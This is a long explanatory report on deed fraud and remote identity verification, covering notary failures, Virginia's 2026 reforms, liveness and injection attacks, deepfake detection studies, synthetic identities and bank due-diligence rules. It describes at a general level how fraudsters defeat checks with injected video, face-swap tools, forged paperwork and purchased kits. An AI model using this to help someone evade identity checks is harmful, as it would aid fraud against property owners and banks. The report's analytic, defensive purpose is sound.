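Another problem is the careless or corrupt notary who has a real seal but skips the identity check or certifies an appearance that never happened. According to the handbook, failure to require personal appearance is the most frequent charge of official misconduct in Virginia. Jones and colleagues report that two-thirds of notary misconduct cases in Colorado involve an absent signer. The requests can sound innocent. A colleague asks for a stamp on a deed that a sick relative has supposedly signed at home, or an employer wants company papers notarized before the director is back. Some fraudsters pay the notary. Better forgery detection doesn't help in these cases, because nobody presents an identity document to examine.

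In the third case, no notary takes part. Someone forges the seal and signature, or uses a stolen stamp, and sends the deed to be recorded. Forgers once had to go to the clerk's office and pull a deed to copy a notary's seal. Counties have since put many records online, so genuine seals and signatures are easy to find. Jones and colleagues report that fake stamps are also easy to buy. In a National Notary Association survey, dozens of members said their credentials had been stolen or forged. Members of Virginia's advisory group knew of stolen credentials that the state still listed as active.

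In 2024 a fraudster tried to force an auction of Graceland, Elvis Presley's mansion in Memphis, using documents with the forged signature of Presley's daughter, Lisa Marie, who had died the year before. Jones and colleagues attribute the scheme to offshore scammers, as early press reports did. Federal prosecutors instead charged Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman, who pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 2025. They said Findley had also forged the signature of a Florida notary, so no identity check by that notary could have prevented the fraud.

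In Detroit, a community organizer stole more than 30 homes with forged quitclaim deeds, according to Jones and colleagues. A quitclaim deed transfers whatever interest the signer has and guarantees nothing, so it is short and easy to forge. The organizer transferred the homes to entities that didn't exist and then "sold" them.

An outsider can't always tell which of the three failures occurred. In a New Jersey case in the same study, a fraudster made driver's licences in the names of the couple who owned a vacant property, persuaded an estate agent by phone to list it, and supplied a deed that was "likely fraudulently notarized". The fraudster had received half the buyer's money before anyone noticed. A notary may have believed the licences, or no notary may have seen them, and the buyer would see the same stamp on the deed in either case.

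### What Virginia changed in 2026

The Virginia General Assembly's *S 316* (2026) addresses each failure to some extent. From 1 July 2027, new notaries will have to pass an exam and take a four-hour course, including an hour on real estate fraud and the financial exploitation of elderly people, and existing notaries will have to take a two-hour course whenever they renew. Commissions last about four years, so someone who becomes a notary shortly before that date may have no compulsory training until 2031.

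Virginia has required notaries who work on paper to keep a journal since 1 July 2026. For each act they record the time, the type of document, the signer's name and address, and how they identified the signer. They may also keep a copy of the signer's licence or a photograph of the signer's face. The advisory group unanimously recommended journals to help police investigate suspected deed fraud, according to the National Notary Association's *Big Changes Coming for Virginia Notaries* (2026). A journal makes it harder for a notary to claim that an absent signer appeared, though it doesn't stop an impostor. It can also help a notary whose seal someone has forged, because the journal will have no entry for the deed. California also requires the signer's thumbprint in the journal for deeds.

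Notaries must now also show proof of their commission to a seal vendor. This should make it harder to order a stamp in somebody else's name from a vendor who obeys the rule, but it won't stop anyone from copying the image of a stamp.

The act adds a second check on the seller. The settlement agent, who handles the deed and the money at closing, must use ordinary care to establish the seller's identity. The strongest method the act suggests is obtaining the evidence a notary would need. Much weaker ones include comparing signatures and asking detailed questions about the property. An agent who uses any one of these methods, even just comparing two signatures, is protected from liability for relying on the result, unless the agent was grossly negligent or knew the information was false.

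Virginia's clerks still must record a deed that looks complete, even if they find it suspicious. The clerks on the advisory group opposed giving clerks the power to refuse such deeds because they worried that the state's 120 offices, some small and short of money, would apply it unevenly. In Texas, since September 2025, a clerk who suspects fraud can delay a filing, ask for more information and consult the district or county attorney.

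A narrower idea is to have the recording office check whether the notary's commission is valid. Arizona's Senate passed a bill in February 2026 that would have required this for quitclaim deeds, but a House committee adopted a "strike everything" amendment, according to the *2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026) from PRIA, the trade association for property records. The check would catch an invented notary or an expired commission, but it would miss a forger who had copied the details of a notary in good standing, which appear on every deed that notary has stamped.

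### How common the fraud is

Virginia's study includes other fraud figures besides the title insurers' figures on attempted seller impersonation, and they don't all show the same trend. Fraud and forgery made up an average of 19% of title insurance claims from 2013 to 2020, then 27% in 2021 and 44% in 2022. But the FBI's count of complaints about real estate fraud rose only slightly, from 11,578 in 2021 to 11,727 in 2022, then fell to 9,521 in 2023. Reported losses also fell that year, from $397 million to $145 million.

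The two series measure different things. The FBI's covers every kind of real estate fraud and relies on victims to report it. The insurers' covers only owners and lenders with policies, and because it is a share, it can rise when other claims fall. Deed fraud could have grown while real estate fraud as a whole declined. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Realtors, 63% of the association executives, attorneys and government affairs directors who responded knew of deed fraud in their markets within the past year. Their answers show that it is widespread, but many of them could have been referring to the same well-known case.

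None of these figures separates the three failures, or paper notarization from online.

### Whether online notarization is safer

Supporters of RON are confident about its safety. Virginia's handbook describes RON's protections against fraud as "much stronger" than those of the paper process, basing its argument on identity standards and recordings. The Uniform Law Commission's 2021 commentary describes quiz answers or credential analysis as "comparable to or better than" face-to-face identification, but offers no measurements. In a release from the Office of Senator Warner (2025), the head of the American Land Title Association calls the SECURE Act a "safe and secure path" to remote closings, and the mortgage bankers' association also supports it. Both groups have a commercial interest in faster closings, although title insurers also pay when a forged deed gets through.

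The National Notary Association is more cautious. It worries about deepfakes of people the notary knows, about fake witnesses, and about relatives who can answer the quiz. It also wants notaries to go on using their own judgement, however good the software becomes, which is what one would expect from an organisation of notaries. But it isn't arguing that paper is safe. Its paper points out that impostors have always deceived notaries in person, and in mid-2024 it knew of no deepfake attempt in an actual remote notarization. (Jones and colleagues cite one from Florida later that year.)

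The safety claim is strongest for careless notaries and forged seals. An online notary must keep a recording, so if the signer never appeared, the recording will be conspicuously missing. A forger who copies the image of an electronic seal can't reproduce its digital certificate that way, and Jones and colleagues think a fraudster would need access to the notary's account to misuse the seal.

That protection lasts only while the deed stays in its original electronic form. Many recording offices print online deeds on receipt, which removes the certificate and leaves a picture of a stamp. Someone can then cut that picture out of a scan and paste it into another deed. For offices that can't take electronic files, the uniform law lets a notary certify a paper copy as accurate, but the recorder then relies on an ordinary paper certificate again. If the builder has only a printout or a flattened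 scan, an honest online notary's certificate looks much like a pasted one.

The comparison is much less clear for impostors. The online notary has two checks and a recording that investigators can use later. The in-person notary can handle the document and meet the signer face to face, and an impostor who comes to the office takes a risk that one in another country doesn't. An impostor refused by one online notary can also try another without travelling. Virginia's study treats a seller's request to sign remotely as a warning sign, but this is weak evidence against RON, because a seller who signs "remotely" may be posting back a paper deed with a forged stamp.

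The safety of remote online notarization (RON) matters less to a landowner than either side suggests, because even a perfect online system would not stop a fraudster from using a forged paper deed as long as clerks must accept one with a plausible stamp. A buyer is in a better position because they can insist on a particular kind of notarization and ask for the original electronic file.

Neither RON's supporters nor the National Notary Association gives a fraud rate for online or in-person notarization. A fair comparison would need the number of frauds per thousand notarizations of each kind, with forged seals counted separately because no notarization took place. Virginia's new journals will contain part of that information for paper notarizations, but each notary keeps their own journal, and the 2026 act doesn't require anyone to total the entries.

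## Proof of a live person on camera

Online notaries and many banks have to decide from a video whether they are dealing with the right person. They need to check that the video shows a living person, that the face matches the document, and that the video is coming from a real camera now. A recording of the right person meets the first two conditions but not the third, while an impostor at a real webcam fails only the face match.

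People tend to judge at a glance whether a live person is on camera and matches the identity document. Software usually checks these separately, using face matching to compare the person with the document and a liveness check to test whether a living person is there. Some systems also check the camera.

### The Hallandale Beach call

In 2024 someone tried to sell a vacant lot in Hallandale Beach, Florida, in the name of an owner who had died. The supposed owner told the broker that she was deaf and wanted to text, according to Walker's report for the television station WSVN, *‘I don’t think any property is safe’*. The broker asked for two identity documents and found that they matched the property records. A first-time buyer then offered $52,000 in cash.

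Florida Title and Trust, which was handling the closing, already had doubts. Its president, Lauren Albrecht, noticed that the seller had a West Virginia driver's licence, although the property tax bills had gone to Nassau, Bahamas, since 1978. NBC6's *‘It is not real’* reports that when Albrecht asked for proof that the owner was alive, she was told the owner was hard of hearing. A few days later, the seller emailed to say she was ready for a video call.

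On Zoom, a woman who resembled the pictures on the licence and passport looked at the camera. When the others asked her to raise her hand, she didn't react. Albrecht then concluded that they were watching a looped video. Matter (2024) reported in *‘It shocked me’*, for the station Local 10, that the picture on the identity document turned out to be of a woman who had been missing from California since 2018.

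Jones and colleagues describe this as a remote online notarization call, but the only source they cite, Matter's report, describes a Zoom call that the title company set up to verify the seller. None of the three news reports mentions a notary. The case is good evidence that fraudsters have tried fake video on a title company, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried it in a remote notarization.

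The fake was poor, and Albrecht had seen the tax records before the call and was already watching for signs of fraud. She told NBC6 that other title companies might well have accepted the video, since a seller who can't hear has an excuse for not responding. A written request in the chat window would have removed that excuse and been fairer to a seller who really was deaf. Albrecht and the reporters attribute the video to AI, but none of the reports mentions a technical examination of it.

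### Matching the face to the document

A face-matching program locates the face in a selfie and in the document's portrait, converts each into a list of numbers, and calculates how similar the two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. With a stricter threshold, the program rejects more genuine customers whose portrait is old or badly printed.

In 2025, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Ten of the 16 face-matching systems met all its minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems made errors at the early step of cropping the portrait from the picture of the document.

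Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median selfie verification system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones. At that ratio, a system that wrongly accepts one random stranger in 10,000 would accept about one similar stranger in 900. Only one product kept its false match rate below one in 10,000 for similar impostors. The rate for similar people is probably more relevant to fraud, because someone with many stolen identities can choose a victim who looks like them.

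A perfect match shows only that the person on camera is the person in the portrait. In Hallandale Beach, the face in the video resembled the face on the documents because both showed the missing woman, and nobody compared either with the real owner's face. The broker's check had the same limitation, because public property records contain names and addresses but no photographs. A face match is much stronger evidence of identity when the portrait comes from the passport office than when the applicant supplies it.

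### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive liveness check analyses a picture or video the applicant has already taken for signs that it shows a print, a screen or a mask. An active check asks the applicant to do something during the session, such as blink or turn their head. Albrecht's request to raise a hand was an active check carried out by a person.

The rally also tested liveness products against presentation attacks. Three of six active systems met the limit on accepted attacks (the APCER), but only one of 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system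 accepted no attacks but exceeded the 5% limit on rejected genuine users by about a percentage point.

So an "active" product isn't guaranteed to work well, and a good passive one can beat it. A bank ought to worry more about how widely products vary. In an earlier round of the department's testing, the median system had an error rate of 2% on screens and printouts, while the worst had 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The department doesn't publish which vendor produced which result, so a customer knows how a product did only if its vendor discloses it.

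Genuine users have trouble too, especially in poor light. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The test counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone:

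| How the picture was taken | Systems that passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Office light, with a staff member guiding the volunteer | 7 |
| Normal light, with an app taking the selfie automatically | 4 |
| Near darkness, with a staff member guiding the volunteer | 1 |

One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but on one of the phones it rejected 66% of people in near darkness. The second of the three conditions is probably the most realistic, because customers opening an account at home don't have a trained assistant beside them.

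Howard and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results don't directly measure security. But a bank whose customers keep failing the check in dim living rooms will be tempted to loosen it, which would let more fakes through.

### When the video doesn't come from the camera

A detector that checks only the image struggles to catch an injection attack, which replaces the camera's output. As with injected pictures of documents, there may be no screen glare or mask edge to find. The injected video may also be authentic. If someone injects an old recording of the real director, a detector that classifies the face as real is correct, and making it better at spotting AI-made faces would not expose the attack.

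Unpredictable prompts, such as a request to raise a hand, help against recordings because a recorded video can't respond to them. They help less against a live face swap, in which software puts the victim's face over the impostor's in real time, because the impostor can do whatever is asked. A delay or a flicker at the edge of the face may reveal the swap. Some systems also flash colours on the phone's screen and check that the light on the face changes to match.

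Checking the capture device helps establish where the video came from. The system looks for signs that software is simulating a camera, that the camera changed during the session, or that someone has tampered with the phone. This works better in a dedicated app than in a web browser because the app can inspect more of the device. Even when device checks can't identify fake faces, they make attacks harder. An attacker who has to use a genuine camera must put something in front of the lens, where an ordinary liveness check may catch it.

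The device check also has limits. Some honest people have virtual-camera software installed for work meetings, and an attacker with full control of a phone can try to hide the signs of tampering. A stronger check would have the camera's hardware sign its output cryptographically. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and phone cameras remain unprotected. The same experts warn that injection scales in a way that holding up a mask doesn't. An attacker with a working route into a system can use it repeatedly.

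### How good the face-swapping tools are

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight injection tools that people had discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a live identity check. Six preserved expressions well enough to look natural in motion. Two worked better than the others in poor lighting, though mainly in still or pre-recorded material, and none could clone a voice.

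A fraudster needs only one usable tool, and the study found three. But its method doesn't justify much confidence in that number. The researchers didn't run the tools, and they took their findings on face swapping entirely from the tools' own documentation and websites. Developers may have exaggerated what their products did or left out fraudulent uses. The study nonetheless describes late responses to prompts as "consistently observed", which suggests testing that didn't take place.

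The summary is also less cautious than the body. According to the summary, some tools can already impersonate people well enough to undermine digital KYC. According to the later chapters, the tools have limited ability to get past advanced systems, and most injection tools struggle with unpredictable prompts and apps that check their own integrity. The more cautious version seems better supported, at least for early 2025. The sample is now more than a year and a half old, and the World Economic Forum expected realism to improve quickly.

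Most evidence of how often criminals use these methods comes from companies that sell identity checks. The World Economic Forum cites iProov's report of a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024 and Jumio's report of an 88% rise in 2025. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate from Entrust that deepfakes make up 40% of fraud attempts against video-based biometric checks. A percentage rise means little without the starting number, and these companies can count only the attacks they detect.

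### What a certificate covers

Vendors often answer doubts about their products by pointing to a certificate. The established standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only attacks at the capture device and explicitly excludes the security of the system as a whole (ISO, 2023). A product could therefore get a perfect result when tested to this standard and still have no defence against injected video.

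The evidence from a laboratory test is narrow. For example, *Identy PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter* (2025), from the American test laboratory iBeta, covers version 6.3.0 of one company's software on a Samsung Galaxy S20 and an iPhone 15. The laboratory tested the passive liveness check for two weeks. The result is useful evidence for that version on those phones. A bank that installs a later version, or whose customers use other phones, assumes that the result still applies, but Howard and colleagues found large differences between phones running the same software.

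In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), a technical specification that is provisional for three years. It notes that no national or international standard for injection attacks yet existed. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still listed as a working draft on ISO's website in June 2026.

Laboratories score each injection attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and a product passes a level if it withstands attacks scoring up to a set total. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that iBeta sponsored, quotes an iBeta expert as saying that an attack's score may fall as technology advances. This keeps the standard current, but certificates can become outdated. If someone automates the difficult part of an attack, one that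 was too difficult to count at the middle level this year may count next year, and products that passed earlier won't have been tested against it.

| Standard or scheme | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | The tested version resisted the laboratory's fakes in front of the camera | Injection, and the rest of the system |
| CEN/TS 18099 | The tested version resisted injected data up to a stated level of attacker effort | Presentation attacks, and cryptographic hardware |
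| ISO/IEC 25456 | Nothing yet, as it is a draft with publication planned for 2027 | |
| FIDO Face Verification | Matching, liveness, bias, deepfakes and injection, in one programme | Whether the document is genuine, which has a separate certificate |

The last row comes from an industry group, the FIDO Alliance, whose *Face Verification* page reads partly as an advertisement. But the programme is more demanding than a liveness test alone. It involves at least 10,000 tests, according to the alliance, and measures how often an impostor's attack is accepted. That rate is closer to what a bank needs to know than whether one component detected a mask.

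### Whether people can spot a fake

Notaries and bank clerks who review a video can compare the face with the document, watch how the person reacts and ask for something unexpected. They can also use what they know from elsewhere, as Albrecht did with the tax bills. It is much less clear that they can recognise a fake by sight.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, built a test from 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 clips generated by seven recent AI video models. Human participants correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. The paper calls the first figure near chance, but participants did somewhat better than guessing, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. They were still far too inaccurate for screening. If one caller in 100 were fake, a clerk with these error rates would accuse about 45 honest callers for every impostor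 caught.

*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reported better results earlier the same year. Its 195 participants correctly judged 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. They were just as confident about the deepfakes despite getting more of them wrong, so a notary's confidence in judging a face is probably weak evidence that the judgment is correct.

The difference between the two studies may come largely from the fakes they used. Participants in the first study also caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections. One of those collections consists of face swaps and animated talking faces, which are closer to what a live impostor would use than a fully generated scene. The three open-source generators in DF26 took between 3 and 33 minutes on a powerful processor to make a five-second clip, which is too slow to answer a notary's question on a live call.

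Software did worse on the new clips than on older ones. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published research detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% amounts to guessing. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older set of face swaps and talking faces, and between 44% and 70% on DF26. The results show how quickly a detector can become outdated when fakes come from models not represented in its training data, although these detectors aren't the commercial products that banks buy.

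All of these tests used recordings, and the DF26 clips were silent. There seems to be no published test of how well notaries or bank clerks spot a deepfake on a live call. They might do better than the volunteers because they have several minutes of sound and can ask questions. But the volunteers knew that some clips were fake, whereas a notary may go years without encountering a deepfake, so notaries might also do worse. It therefore makes sense to have human reviewers make requests and check facts, and to have recently tested software examine the image.

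### A real person reading a script

Suppose the company's director appears on the notary's screen with a genuine passport. The face matches, the camera is real, and the director turns and blinks on request. When the notary asks whether the director is signing freely, the director looks to one side and reads out an answer.

A director can pass every check described so far while being paid to sign or threatened by somebody in the room. A fraudster may have coached them over the phone, with a story about why the sale is urgent and instructions on what to tell the notary. Or the director may be nervous and reading from a lawyer's notes. The face, passport and camera are the same in all four cases.

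Better liveness software could not fix this weakness. CEN describes presentation attacks as attempts to interfere with the biometric system, and a coached signer doesn't interfere with it. The tests count the director as a genuine user, so a product that rejected coached signers would have a higher error rate.

The four cases also differ in what has gone wrong. The threatened director isn't willing to sign. The deceived director is willing, but only because they believe a lie. The paid director may be willing too, but conceals who they are signing for. If the notary asks only "are you signing voluntarily?", the paid director can truthfully say yes.

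A notary can learn more by asking unscripted questions. They can ask the director to describe the plot of land, say why the company is selling it and explain in their own words what the deed does. They can also ask who else is in the room and request a few minutes alone with the director. Someone who has memorised a few lines will struggle to answer, and an investigator can later see the hesitation on the recording.

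But a coach can listen in and supply new answers, and an AI model can write plausible ones within seconds for the director to read. Honest people give poor answers too, especially in a second language or when a lawyer arranged the whole sale. The notary usually earns a small fee for a short appointment. Where the money goes afterwards is often the best clue to who was behind the signer, but the receiving bank sees that and the notary normally doesn't.

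## Bank checks on customers and their paperwork

The bank that receives the builder's money also knows how long the account has been open and what usually passes through it, and it has a file of what the customer said when applying. It keeps that file under rules overseen by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a U.S. Treasury bureau. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists the bank's duties, which are to identify and verify its customers and the beneficial owners of companies, understand what each customer wants the account for, and monitor the account afterwards.

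Suppose the person behind the Virginia sale is an impostor who needs a US account for the proceeds. They can apply as an individual under a stolen or invented name, or on behalf of the UK company.

### Opening an account as an individual

Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The rule, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, requires a taxpayer identification number from a US person but accepts a passport number from a foreigner. The bank must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

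Banks can largely choose their method of verification, and may use documentary checks, non-documentary checks, or both. Documentary verification means examining an unexpired government document, normally one with a photograph. Non-documentary verification can mean contacting the customer, comparing their details with a credit bureau or public database, asking other banks for references, or obtaining a financial statement. The rule contains nothing about comparing faces, so a bank that asks for a selfie does so based on its own assessment of the risks. A bank that only compared a customer's details with a database could open an account for anyone who knew them.

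US banks may finish verifying a customer within a "reasonable time" after the account opens, and may let the customer use the account in the meantime. Article 23 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will generally require banks to finish before the account opens. Springlex's *Timing of the verification of the customer and beneficial owner identity* (2024) reproduces the article. The regulation applies directly in all member states from 10 July 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026).

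The EU regulation gives banks two ways to verify a person, according to Identigate's *EU AMLR 2027* (2026), a vendor's guide. They can obtain an identity document and, where relevant, information from reliable independent sources, or they can use an electronic identity that meets EU standards. A February 2026 draft of the detailed rules, in Springlex's *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, put the electronic identity first for remote customers. It allowed a remote document check only where an electronic identity wasn't available or the bank couldn't reasonably expect one.

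*AMLA rewrites AML rules*, by IDnow, which sells identity checks, argues that this fallback relies on weak document scans and that the regulation doesn't permit it. The worry about scans is reasonable, because software often accepts forged cards. The legal argument is harder to follow, because the regulation lists identity documents as one of the two routes.

The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, sent its final version of the detailed rules to the European Commission on 1 October 2026 and proposed that they apply six months after entering into force. Unless they enter into force by 10 January 2027, the regulation will start to apply before the detailed rules do.

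### Opening an account for a company

If the impostor applies in the name of the UK company, the US bank has to establish that the company exists. If a foreign business has no identification number that the bank can use, the bank must request government-issued documents certifying that the business exists. An extract from the UK register might well meet this requirement. The extract is good evidence that the company exists, but it is almost no evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it, because anyone can get one. The US rule requires the bank to have procedures for checking the people with authority over the account, but only for cases where the bank's risk assessment calls for it and other methods have failed to verify the company.

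The bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, these are anyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five friends own 20% each, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, so the bank need only identify one person who runs the company.

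The person opening the account names these people and certifies that the names are correct to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies the identity of each person named, and may use a photocopy of a passport to do so. It may take the customer's word for who the owners are, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the answer. The check can therefore confirm that a named person exists without testing whether that person owns any of the company. If an impostor names the company's real director and sends a scan of the director's real passport, the information the bank receives is correct.

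The text of the EU regulation goes further. Article 22, in Springlex's *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), requires details of the customer, anyone claiming to act for the customer, and the people on whose behalf or for whose benefit a transaction takes place. This comes close to requiring the bank to identify the human principal. But the bank will often have to rely on the customer for that information, and the customer may have reasons to withhold it.

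US rules on checking who owns a company became a little lighter in 2026. Banks used to repeat the check whenever a company opened another account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) says that in February FinCEN limited it to three occasions: the first account, the discovery of facts that cast doubt on earlier answers, and any other time the bank's own risk procedures require it. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed making this permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says there is little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. That seems right, since the repeat check mostly produced another copy of the customer's own statement. But a bank may now take longer to learn that a company has changed hands.

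The proposal would also confirm that banks can ask about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors justify it. It would stop banks from accepting a beneficial owner's individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Both changes follow the White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America’s Financial System* (2026), which also directed regulators to consider stricter customer identification rules and singled out foreign consular identity cards as a risk. None of FinCEN's three proposed changes would help a bank tell whether a document is forged or whether the named owner is the real one. Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027.

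Banks may also have less to compare the answers with, because the administration has eliminated most US beneficial ownership reporting (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

### What a credit file proves

An impostor who applies as an individual can use a synthetic identity instead of stealing a whole one. A synthetic identity is an invented person whose details combine real and made-up data, such as a real Social Security number with a false name and date of birth.

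A credit bureau may not expose such a person, because it builds its files from what lenders and other firms report and doesn't meet the people in them. If a bank's query matches a file, the same name, date of birth and number have appeared together before. That could be because someone has been repaying loans for twenty years or because a fraudster has been using the combination for two years.

| Applicant | Match with a credit file? | Does the person in the file exist? | Who is likely to notice |
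|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer with a borrowing history | Yes | Yes | Nothing to notice |
| Honest newcomer to the country | Often not | There is no file | Nothing to notice |
| Impostor with a stolen identity | Yes | Yes, but is not the applicant | The real person, eventually |
| Fraudster with an established synthetic identity | Yes | No | The lender, when payments stop |

The honest newcomer is a real person who may fail the check, while both fraudsters may pass. Requiring a match still stops people who invent details on the spot, and building a convincing history takes a fraudster time. But the history can be part of the fraud, making a customer look reliable to the lender until the last loan. *A New Generation of Fake Documents Is Outrunning Conventional Anti-Fraud Capabilities* (Lemonnier, 2024) describes fraudsters who move money among accounts they control to improve their credit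 ratings, borrow as much as they can, and then disappear. (Lemonnier works for Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents.)

A synthetic identity may also have no victim to notice an unfamiliar account and call the bank. Police who trace the account will find that its named holder does not exist.

The office that issued an identification number is a better source for checking it than a credit bureau, because the office knows whose number it is. If it could tell the bank whether the name, date of birth and number belong together, most mixtures of real and invented data would fail the check. A completely stolen identity would pass because its details match, so the bank would still need to check that they belong to the applicant.

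### Statements, bills and payslips

Banks often want other documents besides an identity document, and these are the weakest evidence in the file. A utility bill supports an address, a payslip explains a salary, a lease shows where a business operates, and a contract accounts for a large payment.

Documents such as bank statements, payslips and leases lack security features like a passport's watermark or engraved portrait. A genuine bank statement is often a PDF that the customer downloaded, so a bank learns little by insisting on an original. Banks can obtain specimens of most passports for comparison, but payslips and leases have no standard design. Thousands of small employers each produce payslips in their own way, and leases vary widely in format.

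Careless forgers used to give themselves away with bad spelling, deductions that didn't add up or an employer's address in the wrong town. AI models are good at avoiding these mistakes. In 2024, Lemonnier wrote that AI could not yet produce a whole document from one prompt and that forgers were assembling generated parts, including the texture of crumpled paper for bills. AI models now format documents and make their figures agree as routine office work.

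People can also buy fake documents. *The Fake Document Economy*, a talk by Maimon, a researcher at the fraud-detection company SentiLink, describes websites that openly sell bank statements, utility bills and proof of income made to get past identity checks.

AI also makes it easier to produce a set of documents with matching details. A reviewer may have a payslip, a bank statement showing the same salary arriving each month, and a lease for the address on both. If one person could have made all three in an afternoon, the matching details add very little evidence that the documents are genuine. Inconsistencies are still a useful warning, and FinCEN lists them among its signs of fraud, but honest people who have just moved or married may also have inconsistent documents.

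The US rules don't fully separate such papers from stronger evidence. They list obtaining a financial statement as a non-documentary method, alongside queries to a credit bureau, even though the customer may have supplied the statement.

### Getting the data from whoever holds it

With the customer's permission, a bank could get account records directly from the customer's other bank, earnings from the employer, or declared income from the tax authority, instead of relying on documents the customer supplies. A forged payslip would then not help an applicant.

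Lemonnier reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that because forgers now fill documents with real data from leaks, comparing those details with a database is "no longer viable", and firms must examine the document itself. He is right that a correct address and date of birth prove little when criminals can buy both. But his company sells software that examines documents, and that task is especially hard with a bill that has no security features. The leaks also don't undermine every outside check. A bank can still ask an employer whether the applicant works there, and leaked data doesn't change the employer's answer.

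How much the holder's answer is worth depends on what the holder knows and on whether it is honest:

| Paper | Who holds the data | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The other bank | That bank may have accepted a false customer earlier |
| Utility bill | The supplier | The supplier may never have checked who the customer was |
| Payslip | The employer or the tax authority | The employer may be a shell company that confirms its own invention |
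| Lease | The landlord | The landlord may be an accomplice |
| Contract | The other party | The other party may be in on the fraud, or a victim of it |

The tax authority is usually a better source than a small employer because it has no interest in the application, though some of its records contain only what a taxpayer declared. The bank also has to find the source's contact details itself, because a call to the number printed on the payslip may reach the forger, or an AI agent answering for an employer that doesn't exist. An impostor who has taken over the customer's login at another bank can also authorize that bank to share the customer's data.

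The sale contract in the last row is the Virginia impostor's best document. If the bank asks why a large sum is about to arrive, the impostor can send the contract, which has the builder's genuine signature. If the bank calls the builder, the builder will confirm that the sale is real.

Identigate quotes the EU regulation as allowing independent information to be "accessed directly or provided by the customer". That puts a bill from the supplier's system and a bill from the applicant's computer in the same category. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) explains that the authority's mandate includes specifying which sources count as reliable and independent. The detailed rules could therefore treat the two bills differently.

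Checking at the source gives the bank more of the customer's private data than a single payslip would, and it works poorly for people who are paid in cash or whose employer keeps bad records. Banks will probably keep accepting paper from some customers, and fraudsters can claim to be among them.

### Successful frauds and counted attempts

The best public evidence that AI-made identities have passed bank checks is a FinCEN alert of 13 November 2024. Banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, and reports describing suspected deepfakes increased from 2023. FinCEN (2024) found that criminals had "successfully opened accounts" with suspected AI-generated identities. They then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque fraud, loan fraud and scams that trick victims into sending a payment.

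Banks may be wrong to suspect AI in some cases, since a forgery made without it can look much the same. The more important finding is that false customers opened accounts and moved money through them, which is true however they made the documents. But the alert doesn't give the number of accounts or the total losses.

In March 2026, Eric Huber, head of adversarial intelligence at TD Bank, told a security conference that criminals could buy what they needed to defeat a bank's identity check for less than $300. According to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026), the price covers stolen personal data, equipment for printing a card and software for generating a face. Sellers offer the kits fairly openly on a messaging app, along with courses in forging bank statements and bills. A Social Security number costs as little as $20 and a full background report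 costs $100. Most of the other items can be reused, so a second attempt in another name might cost about $120.

Huber works for a bank and not for a vendor, which makes his account more credible than most. It is still an account of what criminals can buy. The article reports that a kit is enough to open a bank account in under five minutes, but the demonstration it describes was a video of software getting past the liveness check of an unnamed exchange. That shows that the method worked at least once, and says little about how often it works at banks. (The article also refers to a recent FinCEN warning from November. The words it quotes come from the 2024 alert.)

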